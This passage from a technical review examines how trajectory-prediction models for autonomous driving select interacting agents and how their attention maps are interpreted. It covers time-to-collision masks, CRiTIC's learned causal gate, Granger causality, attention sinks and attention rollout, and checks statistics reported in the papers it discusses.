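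Road-safety research offers no ready-made TTC threshold. *Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety* (2025) calls the choice of threshold a bottleneck in the analysis of conflicts. One established approach fits a statistical distribution to the most extreme values of an indicator and uses it to estimate how often severe conflicts occur. This approach makes the choice less subjective, but it ties the threshold to crash risk. A threshold that predicts crashes well could still be poor at finding drivers who react to each other, because most reactions happen well before a crash is likely.

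Lin and colleagues tune the threshold to make the graph sparser or denser, so a reader needs to see a published figure at several thresholds to know which arrows depend on that choice.

### Does the graph pick better agents to steer?

Lin and colleagues compared three ways of selecting agents: their graph, distance, and a ranking made by people. With each, they ran the generator on 100 scenes from the nuScenes validation set and pushed the selected agents towards collisions. The table gives the share of scenes with at least one collision.

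| Ranking | 1 steered agent | 2 | 5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDiff's graph | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Distance | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| People | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

With five steered agents, the graph also had the lowest off-road rate, at 1.02%, compared with 1.49% for distance and 1.93% for the human ranking. The graph did best on these two measures, as Lin and colleagues conclude.

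Their summary overstates one result by saying that both alternatives were worse by 1 m in final displacement error, the distance between agents' final positions in the generated scene and in the recording. This is true of the human ranking with five agents (7.84 m against the graph's 6.59 m). But ranking by distance had a slightly lower error than the graph with two to five agents, including 5.96 m with five. This may be partly because it caused fewer collisions, since a crash takes cars away from their recorded paths.

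The last column of the table raises a more serious problem. Every agent is steered there, so the ranking shouldn't affect which agents are steered. Yet the graph version has a collision rate of 0.51 and the distance version 0.36, a difference of 0.15, compared with 0.09 at five agents. Either the versions differ in something else, such as how strongly each agent is pushed, or chance accounts for much of the difference. With two independent samples of 100 scenes, the difference at five agents would be about 1.3 standard errors. All versions started from the same scenes, which should make the comparison somewhat more precise, but we still can't safely attribute the advantage at five agents to better selection. With a single steered agent, where selection matters most, distance did slightly better than the graph.

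No version ranked agents by the TTC mask alone, so the experiment also cannot separate TTC's contribution from attention's.

Lin and colleagues offer a second piece of evidence that concerns TTC more directly. Across scenes, the collision score had a correlation of 0.49 with the number of cliques in the TTC graph, 0.01 with the number of cliques in the distance graph and 0.13 with the number of agents.

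The supplement labels these values R², the share of variance explained, but also describes them as Pearson correlations, whose symbol is r. The reported p-values make it possible to check which is right. For a correlation r across n scenes, the test statistic is

t = r √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

The reported p-values show that 0.49 and 0.13 are correlations (r), not R². With n = 100, r = 0.49 gives t = 5.6 and a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁷, which matches the 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ in the supplement. An r of 0.13 gives the reported p-value of 0.20, whereas an R² of 0.13 would mean r = 0.36 and a p-value of about 0.0002. TTC cliques therefore explain 0.49², or about 24%, of the variance between scenes.

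A correlation of 0.49 is still much stronger than the other two. Some of it may result from CCDiff's method, which searches for cliques to choose the agents that it pushes towards a collision. If the cliques come from the generated scenes, the link is even closer, because most cars that collide have a short TTC just beforehand. The correlation also compares whole scenes, so it can suggest which scenes are likely to produce a crash, but not which agent to steer within a scene.

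### Collisions as a test of influence

Both experiments measure success by collisions, which is the right measure for a generator of dangerous scenes. It doesn't test influence between drivers, because collisions often happen when a driver fails to react. Suppose two drivers approach a blind crossing and neither sees the other. Steering one of them slightly is enough to cause a crash, so a ranking that selects this pair scores well although neither driver influences the other. A leader and an alert follower are unlikely to crash, because the follower brakes in time. A ranking that put such pairs first would score badly even though it correctly identified who reacts to whom.

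The human ranking may be an example. If the people ranked agents by who was affecting whom, their low collision rate would reflect the difference between influence and collision risk, not poor judgement.

Testing the graph directly would require scenes in which the true influences are known. Lin and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the design of CCDiff's causal part relies on tuning and is "hard to directly evaluate". They suggest building a benchmark for reasoning about traffic.

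### Other physical rules

TTC is one of many measures a mask could use. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review, lists more than thirty, some of which fill gaps left by TTC. One is time headway, the time the car behind needs to reach the present position of the car in front. Before anyone brakes in the braking example, the two cars have a headway of 0.8 seconds, measured to the leader's rear bumper. A mask that kept pairs with either a short TTC or a short headway would include steady following, and headway also identifies which car is behind.

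Post-encroachment time captures interactions in which one driver yields. It is the time between one road user leaving the place where their paths cross and the other arriving there. In the junction example, the first car leaves after 2.75 seconds and the yielding car arrives after 3.5 seconds, so the post-encroachment time is 0.75 seconds, while the TTC is infinite. Post-encroachment time also shows which car went first. However, it is known only once both cars have passed, unless a model predicts their paths. *HERMES* reports that the evidence increasingly favours combining several such measures over relying on one threshold.

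Lanes offer another way to decide which agents to link. *SparScene* (Mo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) connects two agents only if a few steps through the lane network lead from one agent's lane to the other's. This removes links between cars on opposite sides of a central barrier and adds links between distant cars that are about to merge. It also keeps the link to a leader moving at the same speed, because both cars are in the same lane. On the Waymo benchmark, the model had a minADE of 0.592 m with 3.2 million parameters, against 0.591 m for MTR++ with 86.6 million. Its miss rate was higher, at 0.156 against 0.130. A sparse set of links can therefore support accurate prediction, although this does not show that each link is correct.

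Lane rules can also act as a preference. *Lane-Aware Graph Attention Network for Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Expressway Merge Zones* (Laughter, 2026) adds a trainable bias to the attention layer that favours merging pairs from the start of training but does not mask out the other pairs.

Huang and colleagues go furthest in replacing learned weights with physics. Their model keeps at most four surrounding agents for each target:

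- the nearest car ahead in the target's own lane
- the nearest car ahead in the lane the target will move into
- the nearest car behind in that lane
- the nearest car ahead that will move into the target's lane

It then replaces the attention scores with a fixed coefficient:

c = (d − d₊ + ε) / (d · e^τ)

Here d is the current distance between the two agents, τ is the time until they are closest if both keep their current acceleration, d₊ is their distance at that time, and ε is set to 1. Suppose a leader is 20 m ahead at equal speed, and another car, also 20 m away, will merge and be closest in two seconds, at a distance of 2 m. The distance to the leader never changes, so any τ counts as the time of closest approach. If the code uses τ = 0, the leader's coefficient is 1/20, or 0.05. The merging car's is 19/(20 × 7.39), or 0.13. After the coefficients are rescaled to sum to 1, the merging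 car has a weight of 0.72 and the leader has 0.28, whereas a TTC mask would have given the leader a weight of zero.

On INTERACTION, a dataset of dense traffic, using the coefficient instead of attention scores with the same four agents lowered minADE from 0.097 m to 0.088 m. On CitySim, a dataset recorded by drones, minADE fell from 0.973 m to 0.959 m. Huang and colleagues also tested what each kind of agent contributes. Leaving out the leader in the same lane raised the error on CitySim from 0.954 m to 1.013 m. This suggests what a mask loses when it drops leaders, though the test removed all of them, including those the target was closing in on.

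Huang and colleagues' rule misses a car that crosses the target's path and drives straight on, because that car belongs to none of the four kinds. In the four-car scene, the rule would keep the leading car and drop the crossing car, while the TTC mask does the reverse. A mask that had to include both cars would need both rules.

Finally, researchers can keep TTC and replace the constant-velocity forecast. Wu and colleagues predict several possible paths for each surrounding vehicle with a neural network that takes groups of vehicles into account. They combine these paths with a physical model of the target car to calculate a probability for each possible TTC. On motorway data, the estimated probability of a collision within five seconds was about 3% with standard TTC and below 0.5% with the new measure. They consider the lower figure more credible because motorway crashes are rare. The method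 still assumes that the target driver's steering and acceleration stay constant over short intervals, and it omits weather, road friction and sensor noise.

A better collision forecast does not necessarily make a better mask for influence, because part of the improvement comes from predicting how drivers will respond to each other. In the junction example, a network trained to predict that one driver will yield could forecast a safe crossing before that driver has slowed down. The TTC would then be long from the start, and the mask would never contain the arrow that appeared at least briefly in the constant-velocity version.

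## Masks that the model learns

A TTC mask applies a rule that people chose before training. The alternative is to train a separate network to propose which agents matter for each target, and to let the predictor use only those. *Curb Your Attention* (Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues, 2024) presents a predictor of this kind, CRiTIC. In the paper's motivating example, one car follows another towards a junction, and the two move almost identically until the rear car turns left. A model that relies on their correlation may predict that the rear car will keep following, and a self-driving car that plans around this prediction could collide with the turning car.

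The front car in this example probably influences the rear car's speed but not its choice of route. An edge in CRiTIC's graph either passes on or blocks all information about an agent, so it cannot separate influence on speed from influence on route.

### How CRiTIC builds the mask

CRiTIC first encodes each agent's track, together with the map, as a vector s_i that contains nothing about the other agents. A "causal discovery network" then scores every pair by message passing. It computes a message for each pair, adds up the messages that reach each agent, and combines the sum with the agent's own vector. From two of these updated vectors it computes an edge score between 0 and 1:

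h_i = f(s_i, Σ_j m(s_i, s_j))

e_ij = g(h_i, h_j)

Here f, m and g are small neural networks, and every agent's edge to itself is fixed at 1. The order of the two vectors in g matters, so e_ij and e_ji can differ. The indices are easy to misread, as in CCDiff, because the text describes an edge from i to j as the influence of i on j, but the gate multiplies e_ij by the attention i gives to j.

During training, CRiTIC adds random noise to each score and pushes the result towards 0 or 1. Each edge is then almost fully on or off, but its value still varies smoothly with the score, which gradient-based training requires.

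If nothing limited the edges, the network could give every pair a score of 1 and the mask would have no effect. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore choose a target share of edges, p, and penalise the network for departing from it. If q is the network's probability of an edge, the penalty is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

With p = 0.1, the penalty is zero at q = 0.1, 0.51 at q = 0.5 and 1.76 at q = 0.9. It applies equally to all pairs, so it controls roughly how many edges remain, while which ones remain depends mainly on the prediction error.

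A reconstruction task provides a second training signal. CRiTIC splits each agent's history into three periods, hides some of the entries at random, and uses a small graph network to fill them in. Information can reach a hidden entry only along the proposed edges, from the same period or an earlier one. An edge is useful for this task if one agent's motion helps recover another's.

The gate itself works inside the attention layers of the predictor:

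output_i = Σ_j α_ij [e_ij v_j + η (1 − e_ij) n_j]

Here v_j is agent j's normalised value vector, n_j is random noise and η is the noise strength. The more the gate blocks an agent, the more noise replaces that agent's information.

In the four-car scene, the target's row has attention weights of 0.30 for the target itself, 0.25 for the crossing car, 0.35 for the leading car and 0.10 for the parked car. If their edge scores are 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05, the leading car contributes its value with a weight of 0.28 and noise with a weight of 0.07η, while the parked car's weights are 0.005 and 0.095η. The network can reduce the noise from the parked car by raising that car's edge score, but this increases the sparsity penalty. It can also lower the car's attention weight, so training with the gate changes the attention map as well.

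After training, η is zero and a threshold turns each score into 0 or 1. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the crossing and leading cars and blocks the parked one. Raising or lowering the threshold gives a sparser or denser graph without retraining.

An agent can still have influence in the model when its edge is missing. The gate acts after the softmax, so deleting the parked car would raise the other weights, as with CCDiff's mask. The parked car also sends messages in the discovery network, where it can change the edge scores of other pairs.

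### Robustness and its price

Ahmadi and colleagues tested CRiTIC on Waymo scenes by deleting every agent that human labellers had not marked as relevant to the Waymo car, which should barely change a good model's prediction for that car. They compared CRiTIC with MTR, the attention-based predictor it is built on. The table gives results for models trained to predict only the Waymo car.

| Model | minADE, all agents present | minADE, irrelevant agents deleted | Average change per scene | Change relative to minADE |
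|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.339 m | 0.360 m | 0.073 m | 21.5% |
| CRiTIC, 20% of edges | 0.362 m | 0.380 m | 0.058 m | 16.0% |
| CRiTIC, 4% of edges | 0.389 m | 0.399 m | 0.039 m | 9.9% |

The fourth column averages the absolute change in error across scenes, so increases and decreases don't cancel out. This is why MTR's figure of 0.073 m is much larger than the 0.021 m rise in its average error.

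CRiTIC's predictions are steadier but less accurate. Its error is 0.050 m (about 15%) higher than MTR's with 4% of edges and 0.023 m (about 7%) higher with 20%. MTR was more accurate than either version of CRiTIC even after the deletions. CRiTIC's higher error also makes its results in the last column look slightly better, because that error is the denominator. Dividing by MTR's error instead would give 11.4% and 17.1%, which is still a clear improvement.

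On Waymo's standard benchmark, CRiTIC had a minADE of 0.603 m and MTR had 0.605 m, so a learned gate need not reduce accuracy. But the benchmark table does not give the share of edges that CRiTIC kept, so it is unclear whether the version that kept 4% of edges, which was much more robust, would also match MTR.

The test has an obvious loophole, which Ahmadi and colleagues point out. A model that ignores all surrounding agents is perfectly robust, because deleting them cannot change its output. A formula that extends the target's path at constant speed would score 0% in the last column. They advise treating robustness and sparsity as a trade-off, and leave the choice of threshold to a safety analysis. ("Sparsity" in their paper means the share of possible edges that the graph keeps, so a sparsity of 4% is a very sparse graph.)

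Human labels suggest that 4% may be too few. Roelofs and colleagues report that labellers marked an average of 13% of the agents in a scene as relevant to the Waymo car. If CRiTIC kept 4% of the other agents for that car, it would keep at most about a third of the relevant ones. This is only a rough guide, because the car's own row could be denser than the rest of the graph. The published robustness results cover only the deletion of irrelevant agents. Deleting the relevant agents would be a useful second test, since a model that ignores all other agents would not respond.

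CRiTIC was still more robust than the other models with the threshold set to keep every edge, so the gate does not account for all of its robustness. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that limiting information during training had aligned the attention weights with the graph. If so, a figure of the graph leaves out part of what the training changed.

### Agreement with human labels

Ahmadi and colleagues also checked whether the surrounding agents with high edge scores were the ones that people had marked. For a given cut-off on the edge score, precision is the share of agents above the cut-off that people had marked, and recall is the share of marked agents that are above it. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises precision over all levels of recall. CRiTIC's area was 0.373, or 0.348 without the reconstruction task.

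Ranking the agents at random would give a precision of about 0.13 at every cut-off, because labellers marked about 13% of agents. CRiTIC's score is nearly three times that, but far from the maximum of 1. At a typical level of recall, most of the agents it selects are ones no labeller marked.

Some of the disagreement comes from a difference in time span, not from the gate. The labellers watched 20-second clips and marked agents that mattered at any point, while CRiTIC receives only 1.1 seconds of history, so it cannot identify a cyclist who becomes relevant ten seconds later.

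A comparison with ranking agents by distance would be more informative than one with a random order. Marked agents were 28 m from the Waymo car on average, against 49 m for all agents, so ranking by distance should also beat a random order. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much the network has learned beyond the rule that nearby agents matter more.

The same experiment shows what each part of the discovery network contributes. Without the network, deleting irrelevant agents changed the error by 23.6%. Adding message passing and the gate reduced this change to 15.7%, and adding the reconstruction task reduced it further to 15.4%. So reconstruction improved agreement with the labels more than it improved robustness.

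### What Granger causality licenses

Ahmadi and colleagues call CRiTIC's edges causal on the basis of Granger causality, an idea from a 1969 paper by Clive Granger. One series of measurements, X, Granger-causes another, Y, if the past of X helps to predict the future of Y beyond what Y's own past provides. Löwe, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Amortized Causal Discovery*, use a version for many interacting series:

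x_j(t + 1) = g_j(pasts of all the series) + noise

Series i Granger-causes series j if changing i's past can change the output of g_j.

This version can include the steady leader that a TTC mask drops. While both cars hold their speed, the leader's track adds almost nothing to a forecast of the follower, so one recording may show no link. But g_j still depends on the leader, because the result would change if the leader braked. A network can learn this from recordings in which leaders brake, then apply it to a scene in which no one does.

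Learning across recordings in this way is the main idea of amortized causal discovery. It builds on *Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems* (Kipf, Fetaya and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the two-part design that CRiTIC adapts. An encoder infers a graph from observed tracks, and a decoder predicts motion by passing information only along the graph's edges. Kipf and colleagues warn that the decoder may learn to predict motion without using the graph, because constant velocity is such a good forecast over one short time step that leaving out all interactions barely raises the error. They trained the decoder to predict ten steps at a time so that the error from leaving out interactions could build up.

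These methods work well where the true links are known. On simulated oscillators, Löwe and colleagues' method had a 0.952 probability of ranking a real link above a false one, compared with 0.647 for the best earlier method they tested. All their experiments used simulated data, and they describe the results as "not particularly realistic" for that reason.

A Granger link matches a causal link only if the data include every relevant variable and no influence acts instantly. Traffic data often fail the first condition. Suppose two cars in neighbouring lanes approach a pedestrian whom the sensors have missed. The front car brakes, and a second later the rear car brakes for the same pedestrian. The front car's past helps to predict the rear car's motion, so a network is likely to keep the edge between them, even though the rear car would have braked without the front car there.

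*Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (2026) calls the requirement to observe all common causes "causal sufficiency" and describes it as the link between a statement about prediction and one about mechanisms. An unobserved intermediary is less of a problem than an unobserved common cause. If the front car made an unseen cyclist swerve and the cyclist made the second driver brake, the edge between the two cars would correctly reflect an indirect influence.

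More data will not necessarily expose a false link. According to *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (2025), a hidden common cause can produce a predictive link that stays stable across environments. Drivers in every city brake for pedestrians, so two cars braking for the same pedestrian would be correlated wherever the data was recorded. The paper's method looks for places where an intervention has changed the system. Ordinary traffic recordings contain no deliberate interventions, and Ahmadi and colleagues leave hidden common causes to future work.

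CRiTIC's reconstruction task is also looser than Granger's definition. Each of its three periods lasts about a third of a second, and edges can carry information between agents within the same period. If two cars slow down together, the motion of each can therefore help to reconstruct the other's, even if neither acted first.

### Other driving models with interaction graphs

In other models, researchers supply more of the graph. *FJMP* (Rowe, Ethier and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to classify each pair of agents as "no interaction", "m influences n" or "n influences m". The training labels come from applying a stricter version of M2I's arrival-order rule to the true future paths. Under this version, two agents interact only if they occupy the same place within a set time of each other. The model breaks any loops in the graph by deleting the least probable edges. It then predicts the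 influencers' paths and uses them to predict the paths of the agents that react.

Unlike an edge in CRiTIC, an edge in FJMP has a physical definition, but the network learns to predict the labels that a hand-set rule assigns rather than to discover influence. The rule also misses the influence of passing cars on a pedestrian who waits at the kerb for a gap, because their paths never cross.

Rowe and colleagues tested how many edges the predictor needs, using graphs built from the true futures. On the INTERACTION dataset, the error at the end of the predicted path was 0.643 m without a graph, 0.626 m with 4.5% of pairs connected and 0.623 m with 18% connected. The sparser graph gave 85% of the denser graph's improvement with a quarter of the edges, and made prediction faster. This may not hold for graphs built without knowledge of the future.

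Graphs learned without such labels do less well. *Studying the Effect of Explicit Interaction Representations on Learning Scene-level Distributions* (Mészáros, Alonso-Mora and Kober, 2025) compared several kinds of graph within one network on four driving datasets. Learning the connections purely from data worsened performance more often than not, while clear rules, such as which agent passes first, often improved it. One of the paper's rules handles the waiting pedestrian by speeding up stationary or slow agents and checking whether their paths would then have crossed.

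Their study also shows why an arrow's direction can be arbitrary. The joint probability of two paths can be split in either order:

P(A, B) = P(A) P(B | A) = P(B) P(A | B)

A model can predict car A first and then car B given A, or the reverse, and both orders are mathematically valid. A good joint prediction therefore does not prove that the model has correctly identified which driver acted and which reacted.

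Some recent models use "causal" more loosely. *Causality-Aware End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Ego-Centric Joint Scene Modeling* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents CaAD, which plans a self-driving car's path from camera images. During training, CaAD identifies the agents that matter by checking whether any of an agent's predicted paths would collide with the route the car actually took. This check is a geometric rule rather than a learned gate, and the part of the model that uses it is absent at test time.

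The choice of rule still matters. Without later fine-tuning, CaAD completed 75.9% of test drives successfully when the rule used only the shape of the route, and 68.5% when it also used the timing. These percentages are consistent with 54 test drives, which would make the difference four drives.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring Causal Driving Patterns for Generalizable Traffic Simulation with Diffusion-Based Distillation*, train one traffic model to imitate another's internal features and outputs. They call what the trained model learns "causal driving patterns", but no term in the training loss scores a link between two agents.

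Links can also represent relationships other than direct influence. *SWIFT* (2026), a path predictor, has separate tables for agents that interact directly, agents influenced by the same third agent, and agents that jointly influence another. The second table would connect the two cars that brake for one pedestrian, provided the pedestrian is in the data. Combining the tables into one figure would hide which type of relationship each link represents.

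A model can also filter information without a graph. Jost and colleagues add a module that compresses what the predictor receives about surrounding agents, given the target's own motion. Training balances how useful this information is against how much of it the predictor receives. The module made several predictors more robust without human labels, but it does not produce a list of permitted agent pairs that a reader could inspect.

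### Reading a learned gate beside a TTC mask

The main advantage of a gate like CRiTIC's for someone studying a figure is that its edges have a direction, unlike those of a TTC mask. When a driver brakes for an unaware pedestrian, the gate can keep the pedestrian in the car's row and leave the car out of the pedestrian's row. In the four-car scene, it can also keep both the crossing car and the steady leader if both help to predict the target.

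Learned edge scores are harder to interpret than time-to-collision (TTC) values. Anyone can check a TTC of 2.1 seconds from positions and speeds, but an edge score of 0.8 has no unit and can be checked only with the trained network. A threshold of 0.5 can also produce very different numbers of edges in different models.

The score also depends on the training data. If parked cars appeared alongside slower traffic in the recordings, as in the earlier junction example, a gate trained on prediction error could keep them. The sparsity penalty would remove them only if other agents were more useful. Retraining might also change the selection, since Jost and colleagues found that the agents a predictor relies on vary considerably between training runs.

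Ahmadi and colleagues tested how well CRiTIC transfers to new places by training and testing it on different locations and types of road in INTERACTION. Its average error rose from 0.19 m on familiar roads to 0.39 m on new ones, while MTR's rose from 0.14 m to 0.42 m. CRiTIC's increase was smaller partly because its error on familiar roads was higher, and both models had an error of 1.07 m at the end of the path in new places. The experiment did not compare the graphs, so the edges could have become less reliable on the new roads even though CRiTIC's average error there was slightly lower than MTR's.

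## Reading an attention map: which weights to take and how to combine them

Once a mask or gate has settled which agents can have an arrow to the target, the thickness of each arrow depends on which attention weights the graph uses. With two layers of 16 heads, CCDiff computes 32 attention maps every time the network runs. Turning them into one graph takes five choices:

1. Choose a layer, bearing in mind that only in the first does each column stand for one agent's own track.
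2. Choose a head, or a rule for combining heads, such as the average or the maximum.
3. Choose a time step, or several if the graph should show how an interaction develops.
4. Decide whether to plot the weight alone or the weight multiplied by the length of the value vector.
5. Decide whether to stop at one layer or trace information through the whole network.

Each choice can change which agent looks most important.

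### What averaging the heads hides

Attention heads often attend to different parts of a scene. Leurent and Mercat (2019), in *Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic*, trained a simulated car to cross a four-way junction with up to 15 vehicles in view. Its attention layer has two heads, each with a single row of weights, for the car itself. In the published scenes, one head gives weight only to vehicles coming from the left, and the other to vehicles in front and on the right. Both give more weight to vehicles on course to hit the car than to distant or harmless ones.

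Averaging the heads would hide this division. Suppose one head gives a weight of 0.9 to a car coming from the left and 0.1 to a car ahead, while the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The average is 0.5 for each car, the same as if both heads had split their weight evenly.

Averaging also counts every head equally, whatever its effect on the output. The path predictor in *SCOUT* (Carrasco, Fernández Llorca and Sotelo, 2021) worked best with three heads, but one of them dominated the final prediction. If the dominant head gave a van 0.1 and the other two gave it 0.7, the average would be 0.5, far above the dominant head's weight. The other heads still helped, since the error rose by 25% when the network had only one. Taking the maximum over heads keeps specialised links visible, but a head that barely affects the output can then produce a thick arrow in the graph.

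In *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving*, McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict pedestrians' paths and made errors count more for pedestrians with a high average attention weight. In 100 simulated drives, the car hit a pedestrian 9 times, compared with 11 times when all pedestrians counted equally, a difference well within chance.

They also tried weights based on the car's reactions. For each pedestrian, they replaced the recorded path with other plausible paths and took the largest change in the car's controls as the weight. With these weights, collisions fell from 11 to 1. The two comparisons used different prediction models, and the car drove about 50% faster with the attention-based one, so the results don't show that one kind of weight is ten times better than the other. But they give little reason to think the averaged attention weights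 reflected which pedestrians mattered.

### Weights and value vectors

The weights multiply value vectors that can differ greatly in length. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives the example of a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20. The product has length 2, twice that of a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector in language models:

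score_ij = ‖α_ij v_j‖ = α_ij ‖v_j‖

Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector can reverse a ranking. For example, a parked car with a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.5 has a score of 0.3, while a crossing cyclist with a weight of 0.3 and a value vector of length 2 has a score of 0.6. The parked car's arrow would be twice as thick as the cyclist's in a graph of weights, but half as thick in a graph of scores.

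In a layer with several heads, it is best to measure the length after applying the matrix that joins the heads, because that matrix can stretch one head's vectors and shrink another's. Instead of averaging over heads, one then adds up an agent's vectors from all the heads and measures the length of the sum.

Hazard, Bhagat and colleagues (2022), in *Importance is in your attention*, applied the same idea to traffic. They wanted to rank the agents around a self-driving car by their effect on its path without asking people to label them. They tested this on LaneGCN, a path predictor with two layers in which agents exchange information. In each of 2,000 samples from nuPlan, a public driving dataset, they ranked the surrounding agents by their score in the last layer. Then they deleted agents and measured how far the car's predicted 8-second path moved. The table gives the correlation between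 the deleted agent's score and two effects of deleting it.

| Deleted agent | Correlation with change in path | Correlation with change in prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.477 | 0.228 |
| Second highest | 0.341 | 0.116 |
| Third highest | 0.211 | 0.044 |
| All surrounding agents | 0.200 | 0.040 |

The score does carry information about influence in the model, since deleting the top agent tends to move the path further when that agent's score is high. It is less clear how much of the variance the score explains. The paper gives a correlation of 0.477, which corresponds to 23%, but prints 13% beside it. A second table, apparently for the same setting, gives a correlation of 0.512, which corresponds to 26%.

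Hazard and colleagues take the falling correlations as a sign that the model gives most attention to the most important agents. A simpler explanation is that third-ranked agents probably all have low scores, and a quantity that hardly varies cannot correlate strongly with anything. The average change in path for each rank would be better evidence, but the table doesn't include it.

The test also can't show whether scores work better than plain weights, because LaneGCN has no softmax and therefore no separate attention weights to compare the scores with. It computes one vector for each pair of agents and adds these vectors up, so the score for a pair is the length of that pair's vector.

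Length is also limited in any network because it ignores direction. If a car on the left and a car on the right contribute vectors of length 0.6 that point in opposite directions, both cars get high scores, although their contributions cancel out and add nothing to the target's vector.

### Where the weight goes when nobody matters

The weights in a softmax row sum to 1 even if no surrounding agent matters to the target. Three agents that each score −5 before the softmax get a weight of 0.33 each, the same as if they had each scored 5.

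The design determines where the spare weight goes. Leurent and Mercat include the car itself in its row, and in their example the weight goes to that car once the junction is clear. McAllister and colleagues also treat a car's weight on itself as a measure of how independent it is of the others. *Leveraging Smooth Attention Prior for Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction* (Cao, Bıyık and colleagues, 2022) leaves the target out of its own row, so if the scene contains only one other car, that car's weight is always 1, whether it is 5 m or 500 m away.

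Ma, Khan and Cremers (2023), in *Multi Agent Navigation in Unconstrained Environments*, plot the raw scores instead, averaged over all layers. In their example, three vehicles start far apart and all the scores are low, which they interpret as low attention. But the overall level of the scores in a row doesn't affect the output. In a softmax, adding 5 to every score in the row leaves the weights unchanged. The paper's printed formula divides each score by the row's total, so multiplying every score by 5 also leaves the weights unchanged. Uniformly low scores therefore don't show that the other vehicles had little effect.

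Networks often put spare attention weight on one particular input. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies of these "attention sinks", inputs that receive a very large share of attention but carry little information. In language models the sink is usually the first token, and in image models it is often a patch of plain background. Important inputs can also have high weights, so a high weight alone doesn't make an input a sink.

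*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) explains why sinks form, using a task in which a network must output the average of the earlier inputs when a trigger appears, and zero otherwise. It proves that a single softmax layer can do this accurately only if it puts nearly all its weight on a fixed input whenever there is no trigger. In a network with several layers, at least one layer must do so at some position. A layer whose weights don't have to sum to 1 can solve the task without a sink. Many driving situations resemble this task, because a driver should react to a neighbour only if something happens. However, the proof doesn't cover traffic models directly, and most scenes have no fixed first token. The target or a parked car could serve as the sink instead.

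One common test for a sink is to add up each column of the map and look for totals far above the mean. Su and colleagues mention a threshold of 1,000 times the mean, which could never work for traffic. Every row sums to 1, so the mean column total is 1 and the largest possible total is the number of agents. In a scene with 20 agents, a threshold of 5 or 10 would be more sensible.

Another check is to multiply each attention weight by the length of its value vector. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) explains that the sink in a language model has a value vector close to zero, so its large weight adds almost nothing to the output. Multiplying by length would greatly shrink such a sink's arrow.

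Removing the arrow can be misleading too. Suppose a row contains only a parked car, with a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of zero, and a cyclist, with a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 2. The parked car's score is 0 and the cyclist's is 0.4. If we delete the parked car, the cyclist's weight rises to 1 and its score to 2. The parked car had a strong influence in the model despite its score of 0, because it held down the cyclist's weight.

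A designer can also add a sink to absorb the spare weight. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a network that controls a household robot from three cameras. At first, 12 small regions of the images took 31.9% of the attention on the images, which made the maps unreadable. The developers added extra tokens and an artificial sink in every attention layer, with its own learned score and value. Afterwards the attention followed the robot's grippers and objects such as a bag of popcorn it was reaching for. An artificial sink in a traffic model would add a column for "nobody" and make the map easier to read, but the model could still give the remaining weight to the wrong agents.

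### Tracing information through the layers

Information about an agent can reach the target even if the target gives that agent no weight. Suppose car A, the target, follows car B, which follows cyclist C, and a mask sets A's weight on C to zero. In the first layer, B gives C a weight of 0.5, so B's vector now contains information about C. In the second layer, A gives B a weight of 0.4, so C reaches A through B with a share of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

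Attention rollout does this calculation for every path through the network. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced it for language models. They first average the heads in each layer to get one map, W. Most networks also add each agent's old vector to the output of the attention layer, so part of the information bypasses attention. To represent this, Abnar and Zuidema mix the map with the identity matrix, I, in equal parts, and then multiply the results for all L layers:

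A_l = 0.5 W_l + 0.5 I

rollout = A_L · … · A_2 · A_1

To complete the example, let both layers have the same weights. A gives itself 0.6 and B 0.4, B gives itself 0.5 and C 0.5, and C gives itself 1. Row A then looks like this:

| Calculation | A itself | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Two layers multiplied | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Rollout, with the identity matrix | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

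Rollout shows the path from C to A, but mixing in the identity matrix cuts C's share from 0.20 to 0.05. The equal mix assumes that the attention layer's output and the old vector it is added to contribute equally. If the output has a much larger norm than the old vector, C's real share is larger than 0.05.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer network that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time, measured how much the probability of the right answer changed, and compared the resulting ranking of words with the rankings from attention. The table gives the average rank correlation over 2,000 sentences.

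| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout up to this layer | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Raw weights from the last layer were a poor guide, and those from the third were useless. Rollout through all six layers did much better, with a correlation of 0.71, but the raw weights of the first layer did almost as well, at 0.69. Abnar and Zuidema also compared both methods with a gradient-based ranking in a second network, which classified text as positive or negative. The correlations were between 0.08 and 0.13, so rollout doesn't work equally well in every network.

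Researchers still use rollout. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies it to a network that inspects products, and points out that the result doesn't depend on which class the network predicts. Similarly, if a traffic model outputs one path that goes straight and another that turns right, rollout would give the same graph for both. Rollout also ignores the lengths of the value vectors.

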